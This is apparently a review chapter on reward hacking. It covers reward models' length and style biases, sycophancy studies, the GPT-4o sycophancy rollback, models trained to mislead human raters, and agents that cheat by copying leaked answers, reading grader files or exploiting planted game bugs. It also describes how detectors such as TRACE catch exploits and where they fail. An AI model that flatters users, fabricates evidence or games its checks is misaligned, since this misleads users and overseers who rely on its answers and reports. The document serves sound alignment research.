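*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward. This reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, and a formula shaped like the one for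 best-of-n fitted about equally well. With loose KL constraints, most policies did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

The researchers also measured how much length alone explained the variation in the implicit reward. It explained much more in the smallest model than in the larger two, and at every size it explained more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, simplicity bias contributed to the exploit.

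This may also make the KL penalty less useful as a safeguard. A tight penalty limits how far the policy moves, but a larger share of that movement may go towards length. Singhal's results only partly support this. On RLCD, a stronger penalty reduced the share of the reward gain not due to length from 27% to 19%, but on WebGPT it raised that share.

Rafailov and colleagues then added a length correction to DPO. The policy won more comparisons once they allowed for length, but its overall win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. The policies must have been exploiting something besides length.

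### Reward models after the corrections

To reduce length bias, developers now filter the comparisons, penalize length or edit the finished reward model. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of assistants, also has a version that controls for length, and RM-Bench, a test of reward models, controls for style.

Some reward models now have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school maths problems with correct and incorrect answers of about 180 words, and correct answers padded to 477 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several of the newest, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalized padding so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. This is the penalty of 2 in the example above.

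Fein and colleagues could largely remove either version of the bias by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. This gives a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how often the exploit occurs, and length is simple by this measure. A bias against expressions of uncertainty was simple too. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. InstructGPT's reward model apparently had the opposite bias, so either adding or removing a feature can be an exploit, depending on the data. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, was hard to correct this way.

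Formatting and vocabulary, like length, can inflate reward model scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared reward models' choices with those of human raters. The models scored verbose versions higher 60.1% of the time and versions with lists higher 89.5% of the time, though people liked lists nearly as much. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, where the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The tilt in the training data was again slight. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Retraining on examples that penalized the exaggerated versions lowered overall disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

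A good deal of bias also remains on harder tests. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which style and human preference conflict. Average accuracy was 32.8%, below chance, and editing the models' final layer raised it to 50.8%. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with the lowest-scoring reward model. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words, but another language model's rating of their quality hardly changed (4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). Training with the edited reward model produced answers that averaged 285 words and were rated 4.53.

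That is what we would expect after a loophole is closed if simplicity bias protects against exploits. In another experiment, the policy seems instead to have moved to a new exploit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a length penalty. As they increased the penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on factual questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training.

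Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, because hedging adds length, and that the reward model scored the more confident answers higher. This is plausible, but confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out the facts, which would lower accuracy without any new exploit.

They also found that one published method of correcting length bias reduced the correlation between length and reward, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04, but made the four newest reward models favour shorter answers among those to the same prompt. In three of these models, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The pooled correlation was the wrong measure to check because training compares answers to the same prompt.

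### Biases that accompany good answers

Answers grow longer in training partly because length correlates with quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that such a correlation is enough to spread a feature nobody wants. They fine-tuned a model to respond to requests containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that did not, about equally often. They then had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each prompt and used the best and worst as a training comparison.

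Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of these comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. The resulting reward model scored the answer mentioning AI higher in 77% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to about 100%, and picking the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. By contrast, GPT-4.1 chose the answer that didn't mention AI in 79% of matched pairs.

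Reward models that did not share the bias failed to stop it. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models to pick the best of n answers, and mentions of AI still became more common as n grew. This happened because the policy rarely wrote good answers without the word "AI", which made honest behaviour hard for it to reach.

The amplification depended on how strongly the bias was linked to quality. Best-of-16 still raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better, but not when they were no better. The researchers found similar amplification with nine other biases, including promoting Coca-Cola and valuing the model's own continued existence.

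Known remedies reduced the bias but also lowered quality. Two reward-model designs kept the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but their policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. With a third design, the share reached 100% and the policy won more than 90%. Hahm and colleagues planted the link deliberately and say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. The link between longer answers and better ones does arise without anyone planting it.

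### What each side can claim

Length bias belongs in the top left cell of the table of simplicity against sampling, because writing more is easy and every policy already produces some answers that are longer than others. Simplicity and sampling could therefore each explain why it spread. But it is strong evidence against the premise that helping as intended is simpler than exploiting the reward, since the reward models learned length because it was simple, and weaker policies relied on it most.

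Optimists can reply that the damage was mild. Judges still preferred the longer answers to those of the starting model, and the problem was noticeable without special tools. Removing the incentive for length made answers shorter and better on Stack and with Liu and colleagues' edited reward model. Larger models also relied less on length, which fits the hope that more capable models will depend less on crude shortcuts, although the largest had only 6.9 billion parameters.

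How reassuring this is depends on whether the next exploit is as easy to detect. Developers can detect excess length by counting words, but to detect overconfidence they have to know which answers are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward-model biases and found none that measured whether the trained policy became more confident.

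## Sycophancy: pleasing the rater instead of informing the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong or praising a poem because the user wrote it. It is harder to detect than length bias because recognizing a sycophantic answer requires some idea of what an honest one would have been. Raters often lack that knowledge, and they may simply enjoy agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers even when those answers affected their judgements or decisions.

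### How five assistants behaved

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used four tasks to test five assistants trained with human feedback: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's LLaMA 2.

In the first test, the assistant commented on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem. Its comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. One of the arguments explained, correctly, why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument when the user liked it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user disliked it.

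In the second task, the user responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. GPT-4 backed down the least of the five, but it still admitted to a mistake on 42% and changed its answer on 32%. Changes from right to wrong were more common than changes from wrong to right.

When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and credited it to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it.

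The poems are the clearest case, because the researchers had first checked that every assistant could name the right poet when asked. The assistants still often did not give the honest answer. The second task is more ambiguous, because a user who doubts an answer is sometimes right, so giving way is not always a mistake.

### What the comparisons reward

To find out whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict the human choice from these labels alone. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

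Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor under some conditions. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But if agreement raises an answer's chances from 50% to 56%, a reward model that learns this will score the agreeing answer 0.24 higher. That is about the gap the WebGPT comparisons implied for longer answers, and training can amplify it just as strongly.

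The researchers also tested Claude 2's reward model directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that bulls hate the colour red, and had a user state one and ask for a comment. The reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

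These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. An ordinary policy would seldom write anything as persuasive at the start of training. The comparison with the bare correction also makes the reward model look a little worse than it is, since an explanation is more helpful than a contradiction alone. The 45% is more worrying, and collecting more comparisons from the same kind of rater would not necessarily lower it.

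### What was there before reinforcement learning

The reward cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when Sharma and colleagues began following it through reinforcement learning, so pretraining or imitating demonstrations had probably contributed. Reinforcement learning then made it give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers had partly the opposite effect, making answers less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers.

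The researchers point out that training should have removed sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it, and it didn't. Saying that the reward model failed to penalize sycophancy strongly is a weaker claim than saying the reward created it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training amplifies a tendency that the starting policy already has. Suppose that on some prompt a share p of the policy's answers agree with the user's false belief and the rest correct it. After ideal training, the share of agreeing answers has changed by

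p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. The size also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the starting policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. With a reward gap of 0.24 and β at 0.1, for example:

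| Share of agreeing answers before training | After training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1 |
| 10% | 55% | 45 |
| 50% | 92% | 42 |

So a policy that firmly knows the answer, and says so whatever the user believes, changes little.

Stronger optimization can also change whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are eloquent enough to score 2. With β at 1, m₀ is 2.7 and m₁ is 1.3, so training reduces agreement. With β at 0.25, m₀ is 55 and m₁ is 150, so training increases it. A developer who tried only β = 1 would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this reward gap shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

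The effect of model size is less clear. Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in 2022 by having users introduce themselves as holding some view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that the sycophancy they found tended to increase with model size. Yet GPT-4 and Claude 2, the more capable models in Sharma's study, tended to lose less accuracy when a user challenged them. Larger models may be better at inferring what a user believes, which helps them agree, but also more confident about facts, which helps them keep a correct answer when challenged. If so, sycophancy would tend to increase with size on political questions and decrease on questions with a known answer.

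### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has also given an unusually full account of the training changes that preceded a case of sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

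OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, attributed the change to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

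Most pre-release checks did not reveal the problem. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

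By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

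This case gives optimists some support, because the exploit was crude enough for people to recognize within days, and withdrawing the new version removed it. But the decision to release that version was based partly on trial users' approval, so an exploit that wins approval had an advantage in testing as well as in training.

### Raters who accepted wrong answers

Flattery can please a rater without deceiving anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

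For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one learned from judgements of such arguments and one from general comparisons of chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests out of an average of 34. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students of computing or electronics, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

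| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters much less often.

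The researchers also read the outputs. Both the original and the trained model made up evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model's evidence was relevant and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set. A detector that reads a model's internal activations was nearly perfect at recognizing flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

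### Training without the story

The question-answering result has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The policy saw only the opening of each story, cut to fit a limit of about 480 tokens, while the average story was 5,000 tokens long. Another language model judged that for 86% to 88% of the questions, the shortened text lacked the information needed to pick the right answer. In the critics' reruns, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

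The critics then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

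The original study's first author defended the design by noting that human judges in an earlier experiment had also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, but they repeated only one of the three settings, without human raters, so they have not shown that people would have resisted the corrected model's arguments. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the problems, and a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

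The critics seem right that the experiment exaggerates what a competent developer would see today. In the original set-up, the policy mostly could not reach the honest solution, and the reward model could not distinguish it from a good bluff, so the policy could only learn to be more persuasive. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, training improved honest performance. This supports the optimists if developers can always supply the missing information. When no rater can check an answer, the reward model is in much the same position as it was without the story.

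The original study is also still somewhat useful as a study of people. Unlike the reward models, the raters had the story. Few could have read it in three minutes, but arguments optimized to score well with a reward model also convinced the raters more.

### A simple exploit, or a step towards a harder one

Agreeing with the user is a simple exploit by any ordinary standard, because the user's opinion is in the prompt and repeating it takes one easy change to the answer. Wen's models did something somewhat more elaborate when they made up evidence for wrong answers, but this is the same kind of fabrication as the made-up book title, only more convincing.

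The programs are the best candidate for a more complex exploit. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. But the training reward was passing two easy tests, and a program that handles easy cases will pass most easy tests, including a rater's, so the policy did not need to model the rater. This is probably a simple exploit that has become more effective, which matters because it is harder for people to notice. Other experiments directly address the separate question of whether training that begins with flattery can lead a model to tamper with its reward.

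### Attempts to reduce it

Asking for the truth reduces sycophancy to some extent. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, it picked fewer sycophantic answers. In a harder test, a policy instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers about each of the most difficult misconceptions, and a reward model picked the best. Claude 2's usual reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the misconceptions. An ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would still have picked a sycophantic answer for about 25%, because the policy wrote no truthful answers about those.

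Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user's stated belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before reinforcement learning, while changing the trained policy as little as possible. This would leave whatever sycophancy the starting policy had. It could also penalize correct answers, because users are often right.

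Sycophancy has persisted since the assistants of 2023. Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 work that found it even in frontier systems, and other studies in which it continued through long conversations and under varied kinds of pressure. It is less certain how well the standard tests reflect what users experience. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* examines this using four versions of an assistant, from objective to strongly sycophantic, that differ only in their system prompts.

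### Distorted helpfulness or a separate aim

The optimists' second premise was that helping as intended is simpler than exploiting the reward. Sycophancy suggests that for many questions exploiting the reward is simpler, because a model needs to know the answer to inform the user but can agree just by finding the user's opinion in the prompt. It can also agree without working out what is true, so the argument that deceit takes extra computation doesn't apply here.

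Other measures of simplicity don't clearly show that the honest answer is simpler. Carlsmith estimates that acting on the truth rather than on the user's opinion, or the reverse, would add almost no complexity to a large model. Fein and colleagues found sycophancy harder to remove from a reward model than length bias, so by that standard sycophancy is more complicated.

Optimists can reply that sycophancy is a distortion of helpfulness, not a separate aim. On this view, the assistant has learned to be supportive and sometimes overdoes it. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update similarly describes its sycophancy as a side effect of trying to be useful and supportive. The view is also consistent with the comparisons, which favoured truthfulness as well as agreement. If the optimists are right, better data should gradually correct the distortion, and there is no need to expect it to develop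 into manipulation.

The experiments so far do not show whether assistants flatter users out of misplaced kindness, because an assistant that cared only about approval would have behaved much the same in all of them. Researchers could test for the difference by varying whether the user can check what the assistant says. Misplaced kindness should produce about as much flattery either way, while an assistant that sought approval would flatter mainly where the user could not find out.

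In any case, the reply concerns what the model has learned, and an exploit can do harm even if the model has no separate aim. The reply also leaves open what had kept earlier versions of GPT-4o more honest. Sycophancy belongs in the same cell of the table as length, so its spread fits both protective simplicity and unreachability. OpenAI believes sycophancy was relatively absent before April 2025 because another part of the reward had suppressed it, which is a different explanation from either of these.

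## Experiments that make the exploit, or the honest task, harder

The spread of length bias and sycophancy fits both explanations. Experimenters can learn more by making either the exploit or the honest task harder while keeping the other's difficulty the same.

### A leaked answer behind some arithmetic

In the most direct test of this kind, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts leaked the correct answer. In the easiest condition, the prompt stated the answer. In the other three, the model had to work it out in one, two or three steps of arithmetic; for example, 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, however the model reached it.

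With the direct hint, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic delayed this, but the reward ended near 1.0 in all four conditions. High reward doesn't prove that the model used the hints, since solving the problem earns the same reward. But when the researchers gave wrong hints to a smaller model trained with direct hints, it copied them and failed.

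Making the exploit more complex therefore delayed it but did not prevent it. The policy probably sampled the exploit from the start in every condition. In the paper's main maths runs, each training step used 1,024 problems with five answers to each. If the model followed a three-step hint correctly in only 1% of answers, it would still receive about 51 rewards for doing so per training step. The KL penalty also did almost nothing to discourage the exploit. With β at 0.001, going from exploiting the hint in 1% of answers to exploiting it in all of them incurs a penalty of about 0.005, against a reward of 1.

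Both explanations can account for the delay. A harder hint is more complicated to learn, and the untrained policy also gets it right less often. If the policy gets each arithmetic step right 80% of the time, a three-step hint begins with about half as many rewarded uses as a direct one.

A more serious limit of the experiment is that the exploit was the simpler solution in every condition, because three steps of arithmetic are still far easier than the problems, which the researchers had selected for difficulty. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model will hack when the loophole is easier to explore than the task. Their results fit this conclusion, but they never tested whether the model would do the maths if the hint were harder than the problem.

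In another experiment, they put hints in only about a quarter of the training problems and disguised them as problem numbers. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit them where they appeared. Belrose and Pope had suggested that networks resist switching their behaviour on a subtle cue, but a number in front of the question seems to have been enough here. (The hints appeared only on olympiad problems, so the model may have had other cues as well.)

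The paper's main contribution is TRACE, a method for detecting such exploits. It cuts off the model's written reasoning at various points, forces an answer, and records how often that answer earns the reward. A model copying a hint can answer correctly almost at once, while a model solving the problem needs most of its reasoning. Like Fein and colleagues' method, TRACE measures an exploit's simplicity separately from how often the policy produces it. In one maths test, it identified hacked answers almost perfectly, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

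TRACE assumes that exploits take less reasoning than honest work, so it could miss an exploit that took more. This may matter less for models that reason in writing, because complicated exploits may be easier to notice than simple ones. With the harder hints, the model had to write out the arithmetic, and a 72-billion-parameter model reading its reasoning could spot the cheating, which it missed when the hint was direct.

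### One planted bias at a time

The leaked answers were in plain view. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a different team, studied exploits that the policy had to find for itself. In their training environment, CHERRL, a language model scores each answer between 0 and 1 against a list of criteria. A second judge looks for one planted feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

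reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, a warm closing remark, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with a bonus for one feature at a time. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight resulting settings.

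They defined the onset as the step at which the bonus noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Planted feature | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Success when asked for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 95% |
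| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 95% |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 66% |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 100% |
| Warm closing | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 99% |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 100% |
| Warm closing | Instructions | – | None | 99% |
| Layout | Health | – | None | 66% |

Wang and colleagues separate how soon the policy finds a bias from how fast it then exploits it. They relate how soon the policy finds the bias to an odds ratio, which compares how common the favored feature is in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. When the ratio is above 1, training for good answers also makes the feature more common, as happened with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, while a ratio below 1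 means that this training discourages the feature.

Within each set of tasks, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. If the two were unrelated, the three onsets would fall in this order in both sets only one time in 36. The researchers also say that the pattern holds when they change the size of the bonus, but their figures don't support this. They varied the bonus for the layout on instruction tasks and for the particular words on health questions. At bonuses of both 0.3 and 1.0, the feature with the lower odds ratio had the earlier onset. That comparison mixes two sets of tasks, so it doesn't refute the pattern, but only a handful of runs support it.

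Self-praise takes only a sentence at the end of an answer, and the model could supply one 95% of the time when asked, yet the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either set of tasks. Self-praise tended to accompany poor answers, so the honest part of the reward seems to have discouraged it for a while. Neither the length of the exploit nor the model's ability to produce it explains the delay.

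The layout shows the clearest effect of difficulty. The policy usually adopted the other features quickly once it had found them. The particular words on health questions rose from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, whereas the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly changed how fast the layout spread. The researchers put this down to the model's limited skill, since it produced the layout correctly in only 66% of 300 attempts when asked. This is modest support for the optimists, because difficulty slowed the exploit even after training had begun to reward it. But difficulty affected only the speed, and the evidence comes from one feature on one set of tasks.

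The warm closing never took over on instruction tasks, and the layout never took over on health questions. The researchers suspect unreachability, meaning that the policy rarely produced these features in those settings and would have needed a longer run to discover them. The results also fit protective simplicity, because an answer without the added feature is simpler, and training may have kept to it for that reason.

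The simplicity explanation doesn't easily account for the warm closing, though. With the same bonus, the same model was exploiting it by step 68 on health questions. A kind remark is no more complicated after a set of instructions than after medical advice, but it is probably less common there. This slightly favours the sceptics. The evidence would be stronger if the remark had no effect on the clean judge's score, but it may well lower the score on an instruction task with strict rules about the form of the answer.

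CHERRL can't show whether training makes a policy more likely to learn honest work than an exploit, because the same answer can earn both the clean score and the bonus. The exploits still displaced some of the honest work. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score on HealthBench, the test of health questions, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, the lowest score for any feature, and self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction tasks. The exploits that took longest to appear were therefore the most harmful.

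### Harder jobs for agents

Other researchers have made the honest solution harder without changing the exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents that could run commands and read and write files. The study involved no training, so it measures how finished models behave. The tasks included cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up programs. Thaman applied a set of rules to the log of each run to determine whether the agent had cheated, for instance by reading files meant for the grader or inventing results for a step it had skipped.

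In one job, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 used two. It listed the directory, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers. When Thaman removed that file, o3 completed the job honestly.

Each job also has a hard variant, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. Honest solutions to the hard variants took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard jobs. Every model cheated at least as much on the hard variants as on the standard jobs. Thaman concludes that when honest solutions become complex enough, even models whose training normally suppresses cheating turn to exploits.

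A simpler explanation for part of the increase is that a longer run gives an agent more chances to cheat. The last column of this table shows the exploit rate we would expect when a run grows from 12 tool calls to 23, if each call carried the same fixed risk of an exploit.

| Model | Standard jobs | Hard jobs | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
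| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Length alone could account for the whole increase in the models that cheated most, but not in those that seldom cheated, so something about the hard jobs seems to have changed the behaviour of the latter group. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 1.8% is too small to be significant by itself, but the rates of the other models that seldom cheated also rose.

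Some of the extra cheating on the hard variants may reflect extra opportunities to cheat. Thaman says that these variants offer the same exploits as the standard ones, but they also contain more decoy files, and the benchmark's own policy for restricting file access lists decoys among the things an agent should not be able to use.

The benchmark also compares two models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of job. The models succeeded about equally often (77.8% and 81.2%), so a large difference in general skill probably isn't the cause. If reinforcement learning generally favoured honest solutions, we would expect the opposite result. However, this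 is only one pair of models, and they differ in their whole course of later training.

Among Anthropic's models, the trend is reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in 3.9% of runs, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't cheat at all on standard jobs and were among the most successful models. Strong agents evidently don't need to cheat on work of this difficulty. Thaman credits their later training rather than a natural preference for honest solutions, but the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations.

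Thaman also made the exploits harder by moving the grader out of reach, hiding files the agents didn't need and checking each step. The rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). When the easy exploits disappeared, the agents mostly did the job, and few found another way to cheat. Protective simplicity predicts this. Lyu and colleagues got a different result, as their policy moved on to another exploit when they blocked its first. But that policy was still in training and had many samples in which to find a replacement, whereas an agent in a test has one run.

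### Games with the answer in a file

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, kept the exploits more nearly constant. They gave five models text versions of three puzzles and access to a mock file system, which held a file with the solution and the game's source code, where they had planted a bug. A model could use either the solution file or the bug to win without playing properly, and the environment automatically recorded when it did.

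Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. The Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, grew from three disks to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In the third puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the number of random moves used to scramble the tiles rose from 5 to 50. Every model played ten games at each level of each puzzle.

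For most models and puzzles, cheating became steadily more common as the puzzle got harder. Harder Wordle games allow fewer guesses, so a larger number of turns can't explain any increase there, as it might in Thaman's benchmark. In a two-guess game, one model began its reasoning with the source code. It found that when a guess is too short, the game fills in the missing letters from the secret word, and it planned to exploit this.

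These tests count opening the solution file as cheating, but the prompt mentioned the file system and didn't forbid looking around, so some models may have considered it fair. When the researchers explicitly forbade hacks, cheating fell but did not disappear, so misunderstanding doesn't explain all of it.

Roth and colleagues also made the exploit harder while keeping the game the same. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the location of the file with the Wordle solution. At the next, the model had to list its home directory to see the file. At later levels they buried the file among folders, and at the last they encrypted it and put the key somewhere else. Each model played 30 times per level, and cheating fell as the levels got harder. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

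These models can easily list a directory, so they did not lack the skill. They may not have thought to look, which would be a plain case of unreachability. Or they may have read the location in the prompt as permission. Zero out of 30 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, which would be high enough for a training run to reinforce the behavior.

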